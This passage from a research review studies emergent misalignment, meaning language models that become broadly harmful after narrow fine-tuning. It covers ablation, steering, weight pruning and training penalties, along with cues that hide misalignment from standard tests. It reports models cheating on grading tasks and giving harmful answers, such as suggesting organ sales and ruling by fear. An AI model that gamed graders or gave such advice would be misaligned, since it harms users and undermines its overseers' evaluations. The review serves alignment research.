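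These figures measure how much of the three heads' own contribution another copy could replace, not how much of the whole misalignment. They are also based on a preference between two prepared answers, which may not carry over to what the models write. Still, they are good evidence that the three kinds of advice act partly through interchangeable components. The study did not include insecure code.

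The recklessness subspace overlapped across medicine, finance, sports and code, which suggested a common structure. Nadaf removed a version of it derived from the original model instead of a misaligned one, with four directions at each of three layers. Removing this version from a misaligned copy of the model while the copy wrote its answers cut the misalignment rate by about a third, from 27.9% to 17.7%. Removing a random subspace left the rate nearly unchanged, at 28.2%.

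The remaining two thirds of the misalignment could come from other mechanisms, or the removal could be too weak to block the mechanism responsible. Nadaf's data do not show which explanation is correct, so a partial reduction does not prove that misalignment has several causes.

A removal can also hide a tendency without eliminating it. In another experiment, Nadaf edited a misaligned model's weights so that they could no longer write along the subspace, then pushed the activations back in that direction. If the edit had eliminated the tendency, bringing the misalignment back should have taken a stronger push than before, but it took the same push. Nadaf measured the model's preference for prepared misaligned answers rather than judging its conversations. Still, the check is a useful addition to any removal experiment.

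### Keeping the shared part out during training

A researcher can block a component throughout fine-tuning, rather than after a model is misaligned, and see whether misalignment develops. This approach builds on two projects from 2025. In *Persona vectors*, Chen and colleagues found a direction by subtracting a model's activations under a kind system prompt from those under an evil one. According to Li and colleagues, the paper showed that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations along such directions. Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes chosen directions from the activations during training.

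Nadaf reports that concept ablation cut misalignment about tenfold, but the method needed directions from a model that had already been fine-tuned on the harmful data. A penalty on movement along a persona vector failed because training produced the same trait through other directions.

Nadaf's own experiment used the recklessness subspace, extracted before any harmful training. While training the model on risky financial advice, Nadaf subtracted the activation's component in that subspace at each of three layers, on every example. Nadaf then tested the trained model without the subtraction.

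| Treatment during training | Misaligned answers on unrelated questions | Bad advice on financial questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 90.2% |
| Recklessness subspace removed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed | 27.5% | 89.4% |

Without the block, the model gave some misaligned answers in 58 of the 83 groups of test prompts, but it gave none in three training runs with the block. Misalignment stayed near zero after a second pass through the data, and the block worked equally well when the training data were about extreme sports. It still worked after Nadaf excluded the part of the subspace that overlapped with the model's usual assistant character.

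But the model also failed to learn the source harm, bad financial advice, so the experiment could not test whether learning it leads to other harms. The block may have removed a disposition that both behaviours need, as Nadaf suggests, or it may have prevented the model from portraying any bad character. The 0.0% for financial advice is not independent evidence either way, because the same alignment score determines both columns.

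The model might also have behaved well because the block was removed before the test. It might have learned to give bad advice only when the subspace was missing, and stopped once its usual activations returned. The random control does not rule this out, because the model makes little use of the four random directions and restoring them would hardly change its behavior. Testing the trained model with the block still in place would settle the question.

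The result can also depend on where the researcher removes a component. When Nadaf let the activations pass unchanged but stopped the weights from updating along the same subspace, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without that restriction. These runs trained fewer of the model's matrices than the main experiment, so the two are not exactly comparable. Even so, a researcher who had tried only the weight restriction would have concluded that the subspace was irrelevant.

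*BLOCK-EM* (2026) compared a model fine-tuned on financial advice with the original and chose 20 internal features that contributed to misalignment. Discouraging changes to those features during later fine-tuning reduced emergent misalignment in every domain tested. The models still learned the narrow harmful task, which makes this better evidence of a shared part than Nadaf's complete block. However, Nadaf notes that the misalignment came back during a second pass through the data, so the 20 features were not the only possible route to it.

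Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, pushed activations away from a persona direction while training models on bad medical advice. The misalignment rate rose from about 19% to 28% in Qwen2.5-32B and from about 24% to 50% in Qwen2.5-7B, while pushing along random directions did not raise it. Unlike removing the direction, pushing can take the activation past zero to the opposite side. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the increase to training compensating for this. Nadaf reports that removing the direction instead reduced misalignment.

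The same study has some of the only evidence on whether training on insecure code moves a model along the shared direction. When Drake and Eberstadt trained an adapter on insecure code, Qwen2.5-32B moved along that direction, and 3.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they trained all the weights on the same data, the rate was 0.3%, and the instruction-tuned model moved slightly the other way. So the link between malicious code and a shared disposition may depend on the training method as well as the model and the data.

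### Adding the shared part to an ordinary model

If the recklessness subspace can cause misalignment, adding it to a model with no harmful training should produce harmful answers. Nadaf tested this by adding the subspace's leading direction at the same three layers, in amounts proportional to the typical length of an activation.

| Amount added, as a share of typical activation length | Misaligned answers | Misaligned answers with a random direction |
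|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 15% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 19.8% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 45.4% | 0.0% |

At all these strengths, at least 98% of the answers were coherent. At the highest, the model was more misaligned than the copy trained on financial advice. Above that range coherence fell sharply, and at a strength of 50%, fewer than 5% of the answers were coherent.

The direction is therefore enough to make this model misaligned without changing its weights. Harmful fine-tuning may still work differently. The direction came from descriptions of reckless and careful writers, so a strong push along it might act much like an instruction to be reckless. Instructing a model to be evil also produces harmful answers, but the pattern across questions usually differs from the pattern after fine-tuning.

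A more informative version would measure each harm separately as the push along the direction gets stronger. If deception, bad advice and praise for extremists all rise in the ordinary model, one direction can produce all three. Comparing their levels with those in a fine-tuned copy would show whether fine-tuning adds anything else.

### Removing weights that support harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues removed individual weights. In most of their experiments, they studied the models' ability to answer harmful requests rather than emergent misalignment, so they bypassed the models' refusals for testing.

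They began by estimating how much each weight contributes to a harmful reply. Let L be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the reply. A lower L means a more likely reply. The score of a weight W is

I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W

where ∂L/∂W is the rate at which L changes as W increases. Setting W to zero changes L by approximately −I(W). If W is 0.5 and the rate is −0.2, the score is −0.1. Removing that weight would raise L by about 0.1 and make the harmful reply about 10% less likely. A negative score therefore identifies a weight that supports the reply.

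The researchers averaged these scores over 412 harmful requests and ranked the weights. They then scored the weights on 412 ordinary instructions and left unchanged any that were also important for those. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, they took the top 0.001% of weights for harmful replies, excluded any that were also in the top 0.01% for ordinary ones, and set the remaining selected weights to zero.

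The score is only an estimate, because it treats each weight separately and assumes that L changes linearly, so the evidence comes from testing the models after the removal. On further requests from the same collection, harmfulness scores fell by 82% to 95% in three models, while scores on trivia questions fell by no more than 5 percentage points. The effect was smaller on a different collection, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's harmfulness score fell from 0.67 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, so about half of the measured ability remained.

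To test whether harms share these weights, Orgad and colleagues found the weights using one category of harm, removed them, and measured harm in another category. They excluded requests that belonged to both. For example, when they removed the malware weights and measured privacy violations, they left out requests for malware that steals personal data. Removing the malware weights also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. Removing weights found from the other categories similarly reduced harm in almost every category they tested.

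Three controls make this hard to dismiss as general damage:

- Random weights of similar magnitude, in the same numbers from each part of the model, had almost no effect on harmful replies or ordinary tasks when removed.
- The next-ranked weights for harmful replies reduced harm when removed, but consistently less than the top-ranked ones did.
- Removing the weights most important for trivia answers damaged factual recall and harmful replies together, roughly in proportion.

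The last result shows that the method does not always isolate the ability a researcher picks. It can remove harmful replies while keeping most factual recall, but it cannot remove factual recall without also removing harmful replies. One would expect this if writing malware requires facts but recalling facts does not require the ability to write malware.

Standard ability tests can still miss side effects. After the removal, Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2%. The two Qwen models usually answered these questions but often apologized first. A cross-removal table should therefore include harmless tasks that resemble each harm, such as legitimate security work and historical questions about extremist movements.

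This side effect also suggests where the shared weights come from. Orgad and colleagues removed weights from Olmo-3-7B at successive stages of its training, each time allowing its trivia score to fall by up to 10 points. After the model had learned from example conversations, removing weights could cut harmful replies by only 38.5%. After the next stage, in which it learned to prefer better answers over worse ones, removing weights could cut them by 94.1%. The researchers could not isolate the cause, but safety training probably helped make harmful replies depend on a small set of weights. Malware and hate speech might then share those weights partly because developers trained the model to refuse both, rather than because the two are naturally alike.

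### Producing, refusing and explaining harm

The same method can test whether a model needs the same weights to produce harmful material, refuse requests for it and explain why those requests are harmful. Orgad and colleagues removed the weights for each ability in turn. They scored harmful replies from 0 to 1 and explanations from 1 to 5.

| Weights removed | Llama: harmful replies | Llama: explanations | Qwen-14B: harmful replies | Qwen-14B: explanations |
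|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 4.6 | 0.17 | 5.0 |
| For producing harm | 0.04 | 4.2 | 0.00 | 3.9 |
| For refusing | 0.73 | 3.0 | 0.78 | 3.7 |
| For explaining harm | 0.03 | 1.2 | 0.51 | 3.7 |

Producing harmful replies and refusing harmful requests show a clear double dissociation. Both models still refused nearly every harmful request after the weights for producing harm were removed. Removing the weights for refusing instead made them refuse very few, but they could still produce harmful replies.

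Producing harmful content and explaining it are less clearly separable. In Llama, removing the production weights nearly eliminated harmful replies and left explanations good. Removing the explanation weights made Llama's text on harmful subjects largely incoherent, so both abilities disappeared. In Qwen, removing the production weights lowered explanation scores from 5.0 to 3.9, almost as much as removing the explanation weights did (5.0 to 3.7).

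Llama also became worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones after losing its production weights. It still identified almost all harmful requests, but it wrongly classified 32% of harmless requests as harmful, compared with 2% before. Removing one kind of harm might similarly make a model misclassify harmless requests on related topics. In a test of malicious code, a model that treated all security questions as attacks would look safe but be less useful.

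### Weights behind emergent misalignment

Orgad and colleagues then applied the method to emergent misalignment, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports advice. For each, they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples, had it answer another 1,000 prompts of the same kind, and used those answers to score the weights. They then removed the highest-scoring weights from the original model and fine-tuned that model. They counted an answer as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and outside the subject of the training data.

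Removing the weights reduced emergent misalignment in all three domains. In most cases, removing weights found using one kind of advice also reduced the misalignment caused by another, while removing random weights did not. The altered models learned the source harm just as well as unaltered ones, even on the prompts used to choose the weights. This avoids the main problem with Nadaf's block, because the models did learn a harm that could have spread but mostly did not.

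Removing the weights for answering harmful requests before the same fine-tuning reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less. The overlap between the weights for malware and hate speech is therefore not evidence that training on insecure code would produce extremist answers.

These results are evidence that the three kinds of advice have a shared part, but all three use the same format and have similar activations, so spread by similarity would also produce the transfer between them. Insecure code would have been a harder test, but Orgad and colleagues left it out because they mainly used general-purpose models, in which it causes little emergent misalignment. Running the experiment with insecure code on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct would provide that test.

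The way the researchers chose how many weights to remove also favoured effects within the same domain. For each training set, they chose the number that gave the lowest misalignment rate after fine-tuning on that same set, provided that trivia accuracy fell by no more than 10%. A weaker effect on another domain could therefore reflect this choice as well as a real difference between the harms.

### One shared part can serve several mechanisms

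Suppose that a model's ability to write malware is s × m and its ability to write hate speech is s × h. Setting s to zero eliminates both abilities. Setting m to zero eliminates only malware, and setting h to zero eliminates only hate speech. The two abilities are therefore separable in Sternberg's sense, even though both depend on s. Eliminating both harms by removing one part is evidence against fully independent mechanisms, but it doesn't show whether the model has a single disposition or a shared core with parts specific to each harm.

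Orgad and colleagues say that the weights they remove are necessary for much of the harmful behaviour but do not produce it alone, and that a model stripped of everything else does not work. The weights for harmful replies are also spread through the model. In the two Qwen models, removing only those within half of the layers did not reproduce the full effect, whichever consecutive half the researchers chose.

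A failed cross-removal is just as easy to overinterpret. If either of two routes is enough to produce extremist answers, removing one may change nothing, even if both carry the same disposition. In *BLOCK-EM*, misalignment returned during longer training, which shows that models can develop another route. Removing both routes together would show that the extremist answers depend on them.

Researchers could also use the weight-scoring method to look for weights specific to one harm. In the published experiments, the researchers spared weights that mattered for ordinary instructions, but they could still remove weights that malware and hate speech share. A researcher could instead remove weights that matter for malware while sparing those that matter for hate speech, then do the reverse. If the first removal reduced only malware and the second only hate speech, the two would be separable despite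 their shared weights. If every removal strong enough to reduce one harm also reduced the other, that would favour a single mechanism, although a better method might still separate them.

For emergent misalignment, the same procedure should start from a model's unprompted answers. A researcher would fine-tune a model on insecure code, collect its deceptive answers and its praise for extremists, and find the weights that produce one kind of answer but not the other. They would then remove each set of weights from copies of the model trained on insecure code, on bad advice and on extremist writing.

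## Trying to teach a model one harm without the others

Removal experiments take away part of what a model has learned or is about to learn. In the learning test, a researcher instead tries to teach a model to give bad medical advice while keeping its other answers as good as before. If this works, the model can give bad medical advice without the other harms, so they are separable in principle. If it takes much more effort than ordinary fine-tuning, the harms are linked in practice, and the extra effort roughly measures how strongly.

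To show that the harms can be separated, the model must learn the harm it is trained on, because a model that learned nothing wouldn't show the other harms either. Nadaf's subspace removal doesn't meet this condition because it also blocked the harm being trained.

### Penalizing changes outside medicine

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues tried to teach a model to give bad medical advice without making it misaligned on other subjects. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. They first tried mixing in good advice on other subjects. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. The general misalignment disappeared at a ratio of 1 bad example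 to 12 good ones, but by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

A direct penalty on change worked better. For each medical example, GPT-4o wrote a closely matching one in another field, such as finance. During training, Soligo and colleagues minimized

L + λD

where L is the usual training loss on the bad medical advice, which falls as the bad replies become more probable. D measures how far the fine-tuned model has moved from the original on the other fields, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next word. If the original gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the two models agree exactly, it is zero.

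With this penalty, a model could give bad medical advice up to 65% of the time while giving no misaligned answers to the general questions, so the harms can be separated, at least on those questions. Soligo and colleagues also checked whether broad misalignment was present but too weak to detect. Some models trained with a weaker penalty gave no misaligned answers to these questions at first, but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the changes that training had made. Models trained with a stronger penalty remained narrowly misaligned even after this scaling.

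### Why training prefers the broad solution

Soligo and colleagues compared narrow and broad solutions in three forms: a single added direction, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter, each at layer 24 of a 48-layer model. In every form, the broad solution had a lower loss on the medical training data. It also typically needed a smaller change to reach its lowest loss.

The broad solution was more stable too. The researchers replaced each learned change x with

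√(1 − ε²)x + εy

where y is random noise at right angles to x. At ε = 0.6, for example, this keeps 80% of the learned change. At every noise level, the narrow solution's loss rose more. When the researchers removed the penalty and went on training a narrow model, it became broadly misaligned.

The researchers conclude that models become broadly misaligned because this solution is more efficient and more stable than a narrow one. It is still odd that a model that gives bad answers to everything fits medical data better than one that gives bad answers only about medicine. One explanation proposed in public discussion of the result was that a narrow model has to classify each question as medical or not, and training heavily penalizes its mistakes.

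As an invented example, suppose a broad model gives every bad reply in the training data a probability of 0.9. Its loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. A narrow model recognizes 95% of the questions as medical and gives the bad replies to them a probability of 0.95, but it gives the bad replies to the other 5% a probability of only 0.01. Its average probability is slightly higher than the broad model's, at 0.903, but its average loss is also higher, at about 0.28. Most of that loss comes from the unrecognized 5%, where the loss on each reply is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6.

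One reader objected that models are very good at recognizing medical questions and could treat doubtful ones as medical, which would be unlikely to make them give extremist answers such as wanting to invite Hitler to dinner. One reply was that the boundary is unclear even to a model that makes no obvious mistakes. A question about jaw pain might be medical or dental, and a narrow model that is only 95% sure it is medical has to hedge. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether a narrow model prefers the bad reply less strongly on borderline questions than on plainly medical ones.

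If this explanation is right, much of the extra effort in the learning test goes into learning a condition ("only if the question is medical") and is weak evidence of how closely the harms are tied. An experiment without harmful content supports this concern. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues taught a small Gemma model to name a color for each combination of a point and a trigger word. They then swapped two of the colors, but only for words about positive emotions. The model learned the new rule, and its accuracy on every other category of word fell to zero.

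A researcher could run a harmless comparison by teaching a model to be very formal only on medical questions, using the same penalty, and measuring the loss, size and stability of the narrow and broad solutions. If formality were just as hard to confine to one subject as bad advice, the difficulty would not be evidence of a special link between harms. But that difficulty still would not explain why one small change can spoil a model's answers on so many subjects, which seems to require something general in the original model for training to act on.

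### Other attempts to keep a harm narrow

Azarbal and colleagues also tried to teach Qwen3-8B to give bad medical advice without making it misaligned elsewhere, using about 300 examples of good conversation. A KL penalty on those examples worked better than mixing them into the training data, and better than more elaborate methods. But every method involved some trade-off, as models that gave more bad medical advice tended to be less aligned elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning schedule. None of their strong runs was better aligned on general questions at a similar or lower training loss.

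The penalty's effect depends heavily on where it applies. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, penalized changes on the harmful training examples. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this cut general misalignment after medical training from 19.8% to 1.6%, but it also cut bad medical advice from 51.7% to 35.8%, because the penalty counteracted the harm that the data taught. Soligo and colleagues avoided this by penalizing changes only in other fields.

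Kaczér and colleagues had more success by adding good examples to the training data. They chose examples to which an aligned model assigned high probability and deliberately misaligned models assigned low probability, and they left out refusals. The added examples increased the training data by only 5%.

| Source harm | Source harm, no remedy | Source harm, selected good examples | General misalignment, no remedy | General misalignment, selected good examples |
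|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 51.6% | 52.8% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Bad legal advice | 22.7% | 21.7% | 25.3% | 0.8% |
| Bad medical advice | 51.7% | 52.4% | 19.8% | 1.5% |
| Bad security advice | 16.8% | 18.2% | 26.3% | 1.3% |

Each figure comes from a single training run, but for all four source harms, the models kept the source harm and lost nearly all the rest. This looks like an easy way to separate the harms, although Soligo and colleagues got poor results from mixing in good advice. The two groups used different models and training sets, and Kaczér and colleagues selected their good examples, though even randomly chosen ones lowered general misalignment after medical training to 4.4%.

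Training on insecure code mostly did not spread to other harms, even without any remedy. Malicious code may be easy to separate from other harms, but it may also be that a model this small doesn't recognize the security holes as harmful and learned only a coding habit. Training on secure code also produced misaligned answers to 14.6% of the coding prompts, so the insecure examples don't account for all of the 51.6% measured after training on insecure code.

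*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* reports another case of narrow harm. Fine-tuning on good examples made models more misaligned, mainly in the matching test domain, so a model can get worse in one area without getting worse everywhere. But those models never trained on bad replies, so the result does not show that a deliberately taught harm would stay narrow.

### Harm that returns with a cue

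The general questions in these tests contain nothing that resembles the training data. Dubiński and colleagues added cues that do, and found that models still gave harmful answers after three common remedies. One remedy is mixing good data into the training set. Telling the model to answer as a Python string brought out harmful answers when insecure code made up 90% of the training data, and still did when it made up 20%. With that instruction, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned.

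Another remedy is to train the model on good data afterwards. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, harmful answers were rare under the same cue, at 0.41%, but still about ten times as common as without it.

The third is inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behavior or makes it seem acceptable. Researchers hope the model will link the behavior to the instruction and behave well without it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Afterwards, even innocent instructions, such as one to be "maximally truth-seeking", brought out misaligned answers. The same instructions had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

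Dubiński and colleagues suggest that harmful fine-tuning both shifts a model's behavior in general and creates tendencies tied to particular contexts. The usual remedies mostly reduce the general shift. The original insecure-code model shows both effects, with a misalignment rate that rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

In several of these experiments, the model saw both good and bad examples, which might have taught it where the boundary between them lay. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) tested whether a cue can confine the harmful behavior without any good examples. Every request for medical advice in the training data ended with an instruction to put the reply between start and end tags, and every reply was harmful.

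| Model | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |

Training on the same data without a cue gave rates of 9.5% to 23.5%, so the cue had confined nearly all the misalignment. Rewording the instruction about tags roughly halved the effect in Qwen. In another run, the instruction was to begin the reply with "it looks like a duck". The model then gave misaligned answers 17.5% of the time with that phrase and 23.8% with "it quacks like a duck".

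Saxena's conclusion that good examples play no role in creating the boundary is too strong. Saxena's own models trained on risky financial advice gave misaligned answers 6% to 16% of the time without the cue, and adding good examples reduced that rate. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) also trained Qwen3-8B on risky financial advice alone, with an inoculation prompt as the cue. The misalignment rate was 53.4% with the prompt and 11.3% without it. At a higher learning rate, the harm was no longer confined to answers given with the prompt.

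A learned behavior may spread less from some training contexts than from others because those contexts put the model in a more unusual state. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models, each to show one of four behaviors under one of 15 system prompts. The behaviors included mentioning goblins and flattering the user. They stayed more confined to their training prompt when the activations under that prompt were further from the model's default activations. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. For example, a habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely. The four behaviors did not include emergent misalignment, so this is only a possible explanation for Saxena's results.

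### How clean data can tie harm to a cue

Clean examples can also make hidden harm worse. Clarke and colleagues used replies that cheat on small tasks. In one, a user asks for a definition of "genetic algorithm" and says the score will depend on the proportion of technical terms, so the reply is just a list of them. Each cheating example came with an inoculation prompt that described passing the grading script as the only goal. The clean examples were Qwen3-8B's own honest replies to other tasks of the same kind, under an ordinary assistant prompt.

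All the training sets had 970 examples. When every example showed cheating, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When only 20% of the examples showed cheating, the rate was 15.7%. That same model's rate was 4.5% under the ordinary prompt, so a standard test would have missed the change. Extra training cannot explain the increase, because every run had the same number of steps.

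The rates under the inoculation prompt are slightly inflated because Clarke and colleagues reported each run at the point in training when misalignment was highest. Training on clean examples alone gave a rate of 5.4% when measured the same way, so the inflation is far too small to explain the 15.7% rate.

Their explanation treats the model as if it were working out what causes the bad behavior. In the cheating data, the type of task and the cue always occur together, so either could be the cause. The type of task affects the whole request and reply, while the cue is only a sentence or a name. Training favors small adjustments, and linking the behavior to the more prominent feature takes a smaller one, so the model links cheating to the task. It then answers a general question normally even when the cue is present, because the question is a different type of task. Clean examples show the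 same type of task with neither the cue nor cheating, which rules out the task as the cause, so the model links the behavior to the cue.

Clarke and colleagues express this as a regression, a method for estimating how much each feature contributes to an outcome. The share of the trait that appears on ordinary questions with the cue is

S = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

where p is the number of bad examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely their tasks match. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to linking the trait to the task and to the cue. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 bad examples alone give a share of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to about 0.76.

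Those numbers correspond to another of their experiments, in which a model instructed to answer in German wrote number sequences for a user called Michael. A model trained on 5,000 of these sequences never answered in German. After training on the same sequences plus 100,000 ordinary ones, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time. Clarke and colleagues chose the formula's constants for illustration, so the close match is not independent evidence. The formula also doesn't explain why very large numbers of bad examples can sometimes transmit a trait without clean data.

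The formula does correctly predict that less similar clean data has less effect. The misalignment rate was 9.7% when general instructions replaced the honest replies in the cheating experiment, and 6.0% when mathematics problems replaced them.

### Separating contexts is not separating harms

When its cue was present, the model that Clarke and colleagues trained on 20% cheating examples suggested selling organs and stealing identities to a user who needed money. It told another user that a child who might have swallowed a button battery would be fine, and it said that as ruler of the world it would govern by fear. These are among its ten worst answers, so they show the range of harms rather than how common each one is. Dubiński and colleagues also report that the behavior a cue triggers is "not itself narrow" and includes harmful advice, extreme views and deception.

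A single disposition could produce all of this if the cue activated it, as similarity to the training data might. Every harm would then appear with the cue and disappear without it. Such a model would have learned to distinguish two contexts, but its harms would be just as closely linked. Showing that harms are separable requires a model that produces one harm without the others in the same context.

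The narrow models of Soligo and colleagues meet only part of this standard. They give bad answers to medical questions and good answers to general ones. They may have learned only to give bad medical advice, or they may have learned a general disposition to do harm that acts only when the subject is medicine. To tell which, a researcher has to raise other subjects in a medical setting.

In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) came close to doing this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad advice mixed with general good examples, then put a sentence about the user's situation before each of the eight usual questions. For the medical model, the sentence described a medical situation but did not ask for anything. Misaligned answers rose from 5.6% to 58.2%. The good examples had therefore mostly taught the model to separate contexts where it gives misaligned answers from contexts where it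 doesn't. The same may be true of Kaczér and colleagues' earlier results with added good examples.

Mai and Kaczér then changed half of the good examples. They took descriptions of situations from the harmful training prompts, attached them to copies of ordinary requests, and left the good replies unchanged. The training data now included medical situations followed by unrelated requests with good answers.

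| Training data | Good examples | General questions | General questions with a cue | Questions in the training domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | Ordinary | 5.6% | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Bad medical advice | With situations added | 6.0% | 12.8% | 98.6% |
| Bad legal advice | Ordinary | 2.9% | 41.9% | 94.1% |
| Bad legal advice | With situations added | 1.7% | 6.1% | 93.9% |
| Bad security advice | Ordinary | 1.9% | 18.9% | 93.8% |
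| Bad security advice | With situations added | 1.2% | 2.6% | 92.9% |

The figures are percentages of coherent answers that were misaligned, combined over three training runs. After the change, the medical model gave bad medical advice almost every time, but a medical setting no longer brought out most of the other harm. Repeating the good examples without an added sentence made no difference (59.1%), while adding sentences from everyday conversations lowered the medical rate to 22.3%. Part of the remaining 12.8% came from prompts that could be read as requests for medical advice, and without them the rate was 10.6%.

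This is the best evidence so far that training can separate one harm from the others within a setting, but it comes from one fairly small model. The cued rate also combines many kinds of harm, so one of them could have remained while the rest disappeared. The model might also have learned a more specific condition, so that its general disposition now responds to medical requests instead of medical situations. Mai and Kaczér could not test malicious code properly, because insecure code barely misaligned this model.

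A stricter test would use prompts that could elicit two harms in the same answer. For example, a user might ask whether to vaccinate a child during an outbreak and what to think of a movement that blames the outbreak on a minority. A judge would score the answer separately for dangerous medical advice and for support of the movement. One model would train on bad medical advice and good answers about politics, and another on extremist answers and good medical advice. The two harms would be separable in the same context if the first model gave dangerous advice without supporting the movement and the second supported the movement without giving dangerous advice.

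The test also needs a comparison model trained on bad medical advice, with nothing done to prevent the other harms. If that model never supported the movement either, the prompts could not reveal a link, and the first model's lack of support would not show that the harms had been separated. Scaling up the trained changes, as Soligo and colleagues did, would then help show whether the other harm was absent from the first model or only suppressed. Testing for malicious code requires separate prompts, such as a request for a program that calculates drug doses from patient records. The reply could contain a security hole, a dangerous dose or both.
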